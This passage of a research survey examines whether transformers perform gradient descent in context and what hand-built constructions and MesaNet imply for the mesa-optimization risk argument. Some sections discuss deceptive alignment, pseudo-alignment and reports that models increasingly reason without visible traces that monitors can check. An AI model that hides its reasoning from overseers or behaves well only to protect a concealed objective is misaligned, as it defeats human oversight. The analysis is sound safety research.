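Deutch, Magar and colleagues (2023), in *In-context Learning and Gradient Descent Revisited*, repeated the comparison with the smaller model and found a flaw in the similarity measure. Dai and colleagues had scaled every attention output to length 1 before calculating how much it changed.

To see the effect, let z be the output without examples. Suppose that in-context learning adds a random vector r to it and fine-tuning adds an unrelated random vector r′, each √3 times as long as z. Random vectors in many dimensions are nearly perpendicular to z and to each other, so both new outputs have a length of about 2‖z‖. After scaling, the two changes are

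(r − z) / (2‖z‖) and (r′ − z) / (2‖z‖)

Both contain −z, so their cosine similarity is 1/4. Pure noise can therefore score higher than the averages Dai and colleagues reported. When Deutch and colleagues left out the scaling, the smaller model's average fell from 0.19 to 0.10.

They also introduced a stricter baseline, a transformer with its initial random weights, which has not acquired in-context learning. Over the five datasets compared, the average similarity of attention outputs was about 0.09 for both the trained and the untrained model, so such scores cannot be evidence of a mechanism acquired in training.

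The results for attention scores were less clear. Deutch and colleagues measured how similar the changes in these scores were. The similarity averaged 0.22 for the trained model and 0.15 for the untrained one, and most of that difference came from a single dataset.

Deutch and colleagues also noticed that information flows differently in fine-tuning and in a forward pass. In fine-tuning, the error signal travels backwards from the output, so the gradient for one layer depends on all later layers, whereas in a forward pass a layer receives information only from earlier layers. Another existence proof avoids this mismatch by showing that a transformer's forward pass can simulate the backward pass of a smaller transformer, but Deutch and colleagues know of no sign that real models do this.

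Deutch and colleagues tried a version of fine-tuning without this mismatch, in which each layer makes its own prediction of the next token and learns from its own error. Averaged over all six datasets, similarity to in-context learning rose from 0.10 to 0.17 for attention outputs and from 0.27 to 0.34 for changes in attention scores. These values are still low, and they could not rule out incidental causes for the increase, such as the larger updates this method makes.

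The re-examination removes most of the experimental support for Dai and colleagues' hypothesis but does not refute every version of it. The measures average over all layers, so they could miss an optimizer that occupies only a few.

### Tests on LLaMA-7B and GPT-J

Shen and colleagues looked for direct evidence against gradient descent in LLaMA-7B and GPT-J, language models with about 7 billion and 6 billion parameters. Their hypothesis of a universal equivalence is easy to refute, so it is more useful to ask what their results imply for narrower claims.

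LLaMA-7B represents each token with 4,096 numbers. If the input and the label in the construction each have this size, as Shen and colleagues suppose, the constructed key and query matrices have 8,192 rows and columns but only 4,096 nonzero entries, so more than 99.99% of their entries are zero. The real models had a much smaller share of near-zero weights.

This is weak evidence, because the number of zeros depends on the coordinates used to describe a token. Suppose a token has two entries, an input and a label. The product KᵀQ compares inputs and ignores labels if its rows are (1, 0) and (0, 0). If the coordinates of all tokens rotate by 45 degrees, getting the same attention scores requires a matrix with no zeros, whose four entries all have size ½. Nothing in training on text favours coordinates that keep inputs and labels in separate entries.

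It would be better to compare the rank of the matrix, which is 1 in both cases, because rotation doesn't change it. Even then, an optimizer might use only a few attention heads and a small part of each token, so statistics for whole weight matrices could easily miss it.

Shen and colleagues compared versions of GPT-J saved between training steps 310,000 and 380,000. The key, query and value weights kept changing, while accuracy with eight examples in the prompt stayed about the same. They conclude that in-context learning works with a family of weight settings, so a proof about one setting cannot establish that in-context learning is equivalent to gradient descent.

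The fact that weights keep changing during training is a fair point about the proof, but it doesn't count against gradient descent in the forward pass, since weights can change without changing the function they compute, as the symmetries of attention show. Many of the changes may also be unrelated to the tasks being tested. Accuracy is also a coarse measure, because an internal learning rate could change considerably without affecting which category gets the highest probability.

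A test of order sensitivity avoids these problems because it measures behaviour. Full-batch gradient descent adds up the gradients of all the examples, so their order makes no difference. Shen and colleagues put eight AGNews examples in ten random orders and measured how much the next-token probabilities varied. The probabilities varied much more when LLaMA-7B had the examples in its prompt than when it was fine-tuned on them. GPT-J and Qwen-7B showed the same pattern.

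The result rules out an exact match with full-batch gradient descent, but not with every optimizer. As Deutch and colleagues point out, gradient descent depends on order if it uses the examples one at a time. Suppose the examples (x, y) are (1, 2) and (2, 5), the weight w starts at 0 and the learning rate is 0.1. Each example changes w by 0.1 · (y − wx) · x. In the order given, w goes from 0 to 0.2 and then to 1.12. In the reverse order, it goes from 0 to 1 and then to 1.10. A causal mask can also make the output of a network with constructed weights depend on the order of the examples.

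Shen and colleagues therefore also tested stochastic gradient descent, which uses a few examples at a time, and Adam, an optimizer that adapts its step sizes. Both were less sensitive to the order of the examples than in-context learning was. But they fine-tuned for up to 200 passes through the examples, measuring sensitivity every 20 passes, and it declined as training continued. Measurements after one or a few passes would have been a fairer comparison, because LLaMA-7B has only 32 layers and could not make 200 passes at one per layer.

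Shen and colleagues also compared the ten most likely next tokens after in-context learning with the ten most likely after fine-tuning. These lists overlapped less than the lists from two prompts with the same examples in different orders. Fine-tuning was also less accurate. It reached 42% on AGNews with eight examples and needed 512 to reach 69%, which they describe as comparable to in-context learning with far fewer examples. They suggest that a prompt helps the model recognize a task it already knows.

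The difference in accuracy is strong evidence that in-context learning does not reproduce this kind of fine-tuning. The low overlap is harder to interpret. In a control experiment, Shen and colleagues compared models fine-tuned with different learning rates and numbers of passes, and most pairs also had little overlap. All of these models were trained by gradient descent, so low overlap cannot show that two models learned by different algorithms.

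### Which model would the forward pass train?

Dai and colleagues and Shen and colleagues compare in-context learning mainly with fine-tuning of the language model's own weights. In the constructions, by contrast, gradient descent trains a small linear model, and the transformer never stores that model's updated weights. A language model could contain such a learner and still behave very differently from a fine-tuned copy of itself.

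Shen and colleagues tried to allow for this by fine-tuning only the value matrix of one middle or late layer, and found similar gaps. They chose the value matrix because it holds the starting weights W₀ in Proposition 1. But they still minimized the language model's error in predicting the label, which depends on all the later layers, rather than the squared error of a small linear model. They acknowledge that they could not test every possible sub-model.

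A more direct test would take the examples' representations at some layer, calculate the effect of a gradient step on a linear model of the labels, and compare that effect with what the following layers do. Deutch and colleagues suggest using their corrected measures to compare models with shallow learners like this linear model.

### Function vectors in larger models

More recent work on large models has focused on how task information moves through the network. Some attention heads carry a compact representation of the task, called a function vector, from the examples to the place where the model produces its answer. According to Rød and colleagues' review, Yin and Steinhardt compared these heads with induction heads in several language models. Few-shot learning in the larger models depended mainly on the function-vector heads, while induction heads may be a precursor that appears earlier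 in training.

Function vectors fit the idea that a prompt identifies a known task, since the vector could specify the task for later layers. They also fit gradient descent, because earlier layers might compute the vector by optimization. To decide between these explanations, researchers would have to find out how the model computes the vector. They might look for a prediction error that shrinks from layer to layer, which simple averaging over the examples would not produce.

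Other recent studies still use small networks. Rød and colleagues trained small transformers on regression tasks and found that linear examples early in a prompt worsened later predictions of a quadratic function. They say their results are not a direct quantitative claim about frontier language models.

### Reasoning that leaves no written trace

In December 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) reported that models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) presents this as part of a wider weakening of the properties that make it possible to oversee AI systems. In their technical report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) add that some of these properties are weakening faster than they had expected.

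*AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report from 凤凰网, says that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved math problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, without writing down any working. Models tested earlier could only solve problems that would take such a student up to about 6 minutes.

If a model answers without writing out intermediate steps, it must do nearly all the computation in the forward passes that read the problem and produce the answer. The finding therefore makes it harder to argue that forward passes are too limited for complex computation. But it does not show how the model reaches the answer. The model might recognize a familiar type of problem, combine many learned shortcuts, or search through possible solutions. Only search would come close to optimization as Hubinger and colleagues define it.

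The connection with the gradient descent constructions is even weaker. The constructed layers reduce a regression loss computed from labelled examples, which a mathematics problem does not supply. The times of 6 and 40 minutes measure difficulty for students and do not correspond to any number of optimization steps.

A complete account of a model's mechanisms would show whether it contains an optimizer. Anthropic's interpretability team long aimed for such an account by breaking networks down into understandable components and describing how they interact. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) reports that the team has shifted its priorities substantially over the past year, towards research likely to help safety work immediately or within 6 to 18 months. One reason is concern that models do more of their thinking without putting it into words. *A Pragmatic Vision for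 Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar shift at Google DeepMind, away from ambitious reverse-engineering.

The lack of a complete account of the network is evidence neither for nor against an internal optimizer. A very large collection of shortcuts would also be hard to describe, and a failure to find an optimizer counts against one only to the extent that the methods used would have detected it. Researchers can still test a specific proposal, such as a gradient step on a linear model of the labels, without first explaining the whole network.

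## What a construction can add to arguments about mesa-optimization risk

The constructions interest AI safety researchers mainly because of the argument in *Risks from Learned Optimization*. A proof that a transformer can carry out gradient descent gives direct support to only the first of that argument's several steps.

### The 2019 argument as five premises

Hubinger and colleagues define an optimizer as a system that searches internally through possible outputs, plans or strategies for ones that score high on an objective function that it represents explicitly. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle, but it is not an optimizer, because its designer did all the searching. A trained network may be like the bottle cap, with training as the designer. Their paper is about networks that do some of the searching themselves.

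Its argument comes down to five premises:

1. Networks of the kind developers train can contain optimizers.
2. Training selects networks that contain them.
3. The objectives of these optimizers concern the world.
4. These objectives differ from the ones the developers intended.
5. The difference does harm.

A construction proves an instance of premise 1. In 2019 the best support for this premise came from recurrent networks, which apply the same layers at each time step. Hubinger and colleagues cite earlier work in which such networks learned optimization algorithms. They also expected optimizers to be more likely in networks that can store intermediate results and continue working on them later. A transformer's forward pass ends after a fixed number of layers, so it was less clear that premise 1 applied to it.

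For premise 2, their main reason is that search copes well with variety. They illustrate this with a simple model in which an environment has N different situations, each requiring its own policy. Training can supply P bits of optimization, where one bit is enough to halve the set of remaining candidates. Building an internal optimizer that contributes x bits in every situation costs f(x) of the budget, and training divides the rest among the N situations. Each situation then receives

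(P − f(x))/N + x

Suppose P is 100 and f(x) is x². With 2 situations, the best choice is x = 1, and responses prepared in training supply 49.5 of the 50.5 bits. With 20 or more situations, the best choice is x = 10, which spends the whole budget on the internal optimizer. In a 2021 interview on AXRP, an AI safety research podcast, Hubinger gave a second reason, that search is a relatively simple procedure.

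If an architecture could not run an optimizer at all, f(x) would be infinite. A construction shows that f(x) is finite, but not how large it is for gradient descent. Ahn and colleagues treat this as a separate question from expressivity, and the experiments on logic and parity show that training can miss a solution the architecture can represent.

The form of a construction can still provide a clue about whether training would find it. Hubinger and colleagues point out that gradient descent improves a network by small changes, so it may never reach an optimizer that is useless until most of its parts are in place. The regression construction mostly avoids this problem, because each layer lowers the loss even without the ones after it. But the copying layer for alternating tokens brings no benefit until a later layer uses the pairs it creates, and training took about ten times longer when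 the network needed that layer.

Premises 3 to 5 concern what an optimizer pursues and what follows from that. Hubinger and colleagues support them with arguments about training and with an analogy to evolution, which selected humans for reproductive success but produced people who sometimes decide not to have children. They describe this analogy as, to some extent, an existence proof. It shows that a selection process can produce optimizers whose objectives differ from what it selected for, but, like a transformer construction, it doesn't show how often gradient descent does so.

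### How far a proof should change a belief

A proof's effect on premise 2 depends on how likely premise 1 already seemed. Let c be the probability that an architecture can run a certain optimizer, and t the probability that training finds the optimizer if the architecture can run it. The probability that a trained network runs the optimizer is then ct. A construction raises c to 1, which raises this probability to t.

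Suppose c was 0.5 and t is 0.2. The proof raises c to 1, which doubles the probability from 0.10 to 0.20. If c was already 0.95, the probability rises only from 0.19 to 0.20. Someone who already believed that transformers are flexible enough to run most short algorithms should therefore change their estimate very little.

A reasonable value for c depends on how precisely one states the claim. Before late 2022, one could reasonably have been fairly confident, given the results on recurrent networks, that some transformer could carry out some form of optimization. It was more surprising that one attention layer without softmax can perform an exact gradient step. But the risk argument depends only on the vaguer claim, so the surprising result adds little to it.

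The calculation assumes t stays the same, but a proof is also evidence about t. A short construction in which every layer helps might raise t from 0.2 to 0.3, which would bring the probability to 0.30. If the only known construction needs enormous position codes or stops working after tiny changes to its weights, t might fall to 0.05. The probability for someone who started with c = 0.5 would then fall from 0.10 to 0.05, even though the proof succeeded.

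The probability of the whole risk argument also depends on the remaining premises, so we multiply by their probability. If premises 3 to 5 together have a probability of 0.1 given the first two, the proof raises the total from 0.01 to 0.02 in the first case and from 0.019 to 0.020 in the second. These numbers are only illustrative, but they show that a proof about the architecture can't compensate for weak evidence on the other premises.

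### Depth, layer counts and predictions

A construction is most useful against claims of impossibility. *No convincing evidence for gradient descent in activation space*, a sceptical review of the early papers, remarks that nobody looking at GPT's architecture would expect it to do optimization. If someone argued from this that a forward pass of fixed depth cannot optimize, the constructions would refute the argument. They would not refute the weaker claim that such a pass cannot search a large space of plans, since fitting a linear model is a much easier problem.

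The review also asks how a language model would infer from its prompt which loss to minimize, and why learning to predict the next word would lead to optimization rather than something else. The constructions address neither question. Shen and colleagues also doubt that the link to gradient descent holds in pretrained language models.

A construction also gives an upper bound on the number of layers needed for an optimization step. With joined tokens and linear attention, one layer per step is enough. The bound can be worse in other settings. *Uncovering mesa-optimization algorithms in Transformers* points out that with a causal mask, stacking such layers gives a biased algorithm that is probably slower than ordinary gradient descent. The paper therefore uses a different construction, in which several layers transform the inputs before a single gradient step. This construction approaches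 the least-squares solution as the number of layers grows.

The only safety claim that an upper bound on depth can support is that a network is deep enough for some computation. For example, a construction can show that a 32-layer network is deep enough for 32 gradient steps on a regression problem of the right form, but not that the network is too shallow for something more powerful, because a better construction may exist. Fu and colleagues' construction of Newton's method would have needed 29 layers to match the accuracy of their trained network, which had only 12. Showing that a network is too shallow requires a proof that no choice of weights would let it do the computation.

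A construction helps interpretability research by predicting where in a network to find certain quantities. The construction in *Uncovering mesa-optimization algorithms in Transformers* requires each token to contain neighbouring elements of the sequence before any gradient step can begin. The researchers trained ordinary transformers whose input tokens each held only one element, then tried to read earlier elements from the output of the first attention layer. At position 50, they could recover element 49 almost perfectly but not the elements before it. The theory predicted that the network would need a longer history when the training sequences revealed only part of the underlying system's state, and in that case the researchers could recover elements 46 to 49.

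The same paper includes a less convincing test. The researchers reasoned that if trained transformers approximate least squares over many layers, a layer that solves it exactly should improve them. They built one, called the mesa-layer, and a two-layer network containing it outperformed a seven-layer transformer. But the data mostly came from linear systems, for which least squares is a very good method. A built-in solver would help on such data even if ordinary transformers did something quite different.

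A construction provides what philosophers of science call a how-possibly explanation, which describes a way something could come about, rather than a how-actually explanation, which describes how it does. In *Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models*, Oh and Jin (2026) apply this distinction to models that scientists train on natural phenomena. They argue that a model can predict a phenomenon perfectly without sharing its mechanism. A faithful account of the model's internals therefore gives at most a candidate explanation of the phenomenon, and even that requires outside support, such as established theory or an empirical test.

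Similarly, a hand-built transformer may give the same predictions as a trained one, and its designer understands it completely, but neither fact shows that the trained network works the same way. Researchers do have an advantage over scientists in most other fields, because they can read and overwrite every number inside the trained network. This lets them test a how-possibly explanation directly, as they did with the single linear layer, where the evidence for a how-actually explanation is strong.

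### Whether a hard-wired gradient step is an optimizer

Von Oswald and colleagues wrote in the abstract of their first paper that trained transformers become mesa-optimizers. This claim started a dispute on the Alignment Forum, a discussion site for AI safety research. The commenter davidad called the result strong empirical evidence that mesa-optimizers exist in practice. Others doubted that the networks were optimizers in any sense relevant to safety.

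The commenter nostalgebraist objected that the 2019 definition requires an explicitly represented objective, which these networks lack. The constructed transformers compute one fixed formula, which happens to be the gradient of the squared error. They have no general procedure for finding the gradient of any function they are given, so nobody can retarget them by giving them a different loss.

Retargeting a linear attention layer from squared error to absolute error would require building a different kind of layer. The gradient of the absolute error depends on the sign of each error but not on its size. In the worked example, with examples (1, 2) and (2, 4), weight 0 and learning rate 0.1, a step on the absolute error gives a weight of 0.05 · (1 + 2) = 0.15, compared with 0.5 for the squared error. A linear attention layer can only add and multiply, so no setting of its weights computes the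 sign of an error exactly.

Nostalgebraist also argued that without some requirement of this kind, any program could be called an optimizer, because one can always choose a function that is highest when the program does what it already does. Hubinger and colleagues acknowledge a similar problem with defining optimizers by their behaviour, since a bottle cap trivially optimizes for behaving like a bottle cap, so their definition refers to internal structure.

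For a single layer, the objection is stronger than it first appears. One gradient step from zero depends only on the slope of the loss at zero, and many losses have the same slope there. The loss that Ren and Liu used, which rewards outputs for pointing in the same direction as the labels, gives the same first step as the squared error and differs only from the second step onwards. In the worked example, a second step brings the prediction to 2.625 on the squared error and to 3 on Ren and Liu's loss. The objective we attribute to a one-layer network therefore depends partly on how we choose to describe it. To minimize the squared error, a two-layer network has to compute the errors that remain after the first step.

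In the discussion that the summary started, a commenter wanted to limit the concern to objectives about real-world consequences. The summary's writer first replied that if only systems that seek power or pursue such consequences counted as optimizers, the gradient descent that trains neural networks would not count. The 2019 paper does count it. Since the transformers carry out gradient descent on a particular loss, calling them mesa-optimizers is consistent with earlier usage.

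The author then accepted retargetability as a sensible criterion but asked how it would apply to intermediate cases. A network might switch between three losses depending on its prompt, or changing one number in its weights might switch the loss. At some point, modifying a circuit amounts to replacing it, and there may be no sharp boundary between the two.

The constructed network is an intermediate case. The prompt supplies the labels, so it determines which weight has the lowest loss, but it cannot change the loss formula. A least-squares routine in a statistics package has the same limitation, and most people would say it solves an optimization problem. But the routine would not meet nostalgebraist's standard, and neither would a training program whose author had worked out the gradient by hand.

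It is better to choose a definition of optimization according to its role in the risk argument. In the AXRP interview, Hubinger explained that when a model searches through many options, the criterion it uses becomes an objective of sorts, because so much selection goes into satisfying it. The danger is that the model still searches well in new situations but uses the wrong criterion. Retargetability matters because it means that the model's skill and its objective can vary separately. A network with a hard-wired squared-error step is good only at reducing squared error, so it cannot apply the same skill to a harmful goal.

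Retargetability is not necessary for harm, because a search procedure with one fixed, harmful objective could also be dangerous. Hubinger and colleagues (2019) assume that search gives a system enough structure for a coherent objective, but they acknowledge in a footnote that search may be neither necessary nor sufficient.

### Squared error on a prompt is not a goal about the world

A more important disagreement in the forum discussion was about what the transformers optimize. One commenter argued that most functions are safe to optimize, and that the concern is objectives that score outputs by their real-world consequences. Another accepted that the transformers have no such objectives, but held that the result still weakens one argument against expecting deceptive AI, namely that training would not favour an internal optimization algorithm. Arguments that training favours purely predictive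 objectives remain.

In the constructions, the optimizer adjusts the weight of a linear model, and the loss measures how well that model fits examples already in the prompt. The network's outputs cannot change those examples. Each prompt defines a new loss, and the network keeps nothing from earlier prompts.

Suppose the examples in a prompt imply a share price of 90, but publishing a forecast p moves the actual price to 50 + p/2. A forecast of 90 leads to a price of 95, an error of 5, while a forecast of 100 leads to a price of 100 and no error. A system that chose its forecast to minimize the eventual error would publish 100. Least squares on the prompt gives 90, because its loss doesn't include the forecast's effect on the price.

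An internal objective can differ from the intended one even if it isn't about the outside world. The transformers trained on sequences and then given regression prompts are a small example. Their copying layer also links each label to the unrelated input that follows it, which according to *Uncovering mesa-optimization algorithms in Transformers* creates n − 1 false pairs in a prompt with n examples. If the later layers do fit a model to these pairs, they are using a sound method to minimize the wrong loss.

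This resembles what Hubinger and colleagues call pseudo-alignment, where an internal objective agrees with the training objective on the training data but not elsewhere. The only damage is a less accurate prediction. So premise 4 can hold in a network where premise 3 fails, and without premise 3 there is little reason to expect serious harm from the optimizer itself. People could still use an accurate predictor to cause harm, but that is a different risk.

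A gradient step on the prompt could also be one component of a more dangerous system. A planner might use such a step to learn how its surroundings respond to actions, then use what it learned to choose among plans. The goal would then belong to the part of the network that compares plans, which the regression construction lacks.

### What a stronger construction would have to exhibit

A construction bears on premise 3 only if it contains an objective that scores the outcomes of possible actions. A single attention head can contain such an objective in a very simple case. Suppose each token in a prompt lists an action and describes its outcome with two numbers. The first is 1 if the action turns on a lamp, and the second is 1 if it presses a button. The head's weights contain a goal vector g, and the score of an action is the dot product of g with its outcome. With g = (10, 0), an action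 that turns on the lamp scores 10 and one that doesn't scores 0. If the prompt contains one action of each kind, softmax puts more than 99.99% of the attention on the lamp action, and the head copies that action to the output.

This head meets nostalgebraist's standard better than the gradient descent construction does. Its objective is an identifiable vector g in the weights, and changing g to (0, 10) makes the head choose whichever action presses the button. It also reproduces an example from the 2019 paper, in which pressing the button always turns on the lamp during training. A head with the goal of lighting the lamp and a head with the goal of pressing the button therefore make the same choices in training and earn the same reward. If someone later disconnects the button and installs a separate switch for the lamp, the head with the lamp goal uses the switch, while the other keeps pressing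 the button.

The example is easy to build because the prompt does most of the work by listing every action and its consequences. A stronger construction would have to:

- generate candidate actions or plans itself
- predict their outcomes from a description of the situation
- score those outcomes with an objective that stays the same from prompt to prompt
- do all this within a realistic number of layers

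The number of possible plans grows quickly with their length. With ten possible actions at each step, there are a million six-step plans, so a network could not simply give each plan its own token. It would have to discard poor plans early or merge plans that lead to the same situation. A construction that did this could show how the required depth and width grow with the length of the plan. This would be more useful to safety researchers than another construction for linear regression, because it would show what resources planning requires as well as that some optimization is possible.

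Deceptive alignment would require still more. Hubinger and colleagues use this term for a model that behaves well during training in order to protect a different objective from modification. Such a model must know something about the training objective and expect the threat of modification to end eventually. Someone could probably write down weights for a small artificial version in which the prompt states whether training is still under way, but that would again establish only premise 1, for a more worrying kind of optimizer.

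### MesaNet, where the optimizer is part of the design

Building an optimizer into the architecture avoids the question of whether training finds one. Von Oswald, Scherrer and colleagues (2025) did this in *MesaNet*, improving the mesa-layer from the earlier work and training language models of up to a billion parameters with it. MesaNet keeps the usual transformer arrangement but replaces attention with a layer that fits a linear model to the context so far, giving more weight to recent tokens, and applies that model to the current query.

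The layer stores two running sums over the tokens it has read. G adds up the products of values and keys, and H adds up the products of keys with themselves. Leaving out the weighting, the output for a query q is

G (H + Λ)⁻¹ q

where Λ is a learned regularizer that keeps the solution from becoming too large. In the worked example, the inputs serve as keys and the labels as values, so G is 2·1 + 4·2 = 10 and H is 1 + 4 = 5. With Λ = 0.1 and a query of 3, the output is 10/5.1 · 3 ≈ 5.88. One gradient step with learning rate 0.1 gave 1.5, and the exact answer is 6.

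MesaNet uses the conjugate gradient method instead of calculating the inverse directly. This method solves systems of linear equations by improving an estimate step by step. During training, the models used 30 steps per layer. At test time, stopping each calculation once it was accurate enough reduced the average to about 9 steps without a loss in performance.

This layer comes closer to an explicitly represented objective than linear attention does. In the example, the regularized loss for a weight w is

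½ (H + Λ) w² − G w + 10 = 2.55 w² − 10 w + 10

The numbers H, G and Λ therefore determine the loss, apart from a constant that does not move the minimum. If a researcher overwrites G with 20, the layer finds the minimum of the new loss, at a weight of about 3.9. The solver can handle any loss of this quadratic form, but it cannot switch to absolute error.

Whether MesaNet contains a mesa-optimizer depends partly on how the term is defined. *Uncovering mesa-optimization algorithms in Transformers* uses it only for a process that a network acquires through training, which excludes MesaNet's built-in solver. But training does determine what the solver works on, and von Oswald and colleagues write that training discovers the objectives "though not the optimizers themselves".

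The learned key and value matrices determine which problem each layer solves. If the value matrix in the example returned each token's input instead of its label, G would be 5 and the layer would output about 2.94, close to the query. The solver would still work correctly, but it would be solving the task of reproducing its input. Other learned quantities set how quickly older tokens lose influence and how strongly Λ regularizes the solution.

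In the trained models, these problems differed widely between attention heads. Von Oswald and colleagues measured the condition number of H + Λ, the ratio of its largest to its smallest eigenvalue, which indicates how many steps the solver needs. In almost every layer, most heads had a low condition number that stayed constant as the text got longer, but one or two had a large one that grew. The heads that needed more steps often kept nearly all the earlier context, while others discarded it.

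These measurements show how difficult the problems are but not what they are about. We can know that each head minimizes a quadratic loss without knowing what its keys and values represent. A head might fit a rule that relates neighbouring words, or one that connects a name to a description much earlier in the text.

MesaNet's performance gives some evidence that fitting linear models to the context is useful for predicting text. With a billion parameters, it predicted text better on average than the recurrent baselines, though not as well as a hybrid that alternates its layer with a simpler recurrent one. On sequences of the training length, it predicted text about as well as a transformer. On tests of recalling information from the prompt, it scored 41.8% and the transformer 52.3%. If in-context regression helps predict text, training could favour it in ordinary transformers too. But the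 transformer predicted text about as well without a built-in solver, and it may have done so by approximating one or by some other method.

Hubinger and colleagues discussed built-in optimization in 2019 as a possible safety measure. A network with a strong built-in optimizer might have less need to learn one of its own, and developers might be able to specify the built-in optimizer's objective directly. MesaNet offers only part of this. Its designers fixed the form of the loss, but training determines its content. The built-in solver might reduce the need to learn regression over many layers, but it does not compare plans, so it does not reduce any need to learn a planner elsewhere in the network.

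With MesaNet, researchers can use G, H and Λ to calculate the linear model that each head has fitted, so they don't have to search for it in the activations. They would still have to trace how later layers use that model's outputs to find out whether it only helps predict the next word or also supplies forecasts to a part of the network that chooses between actions.
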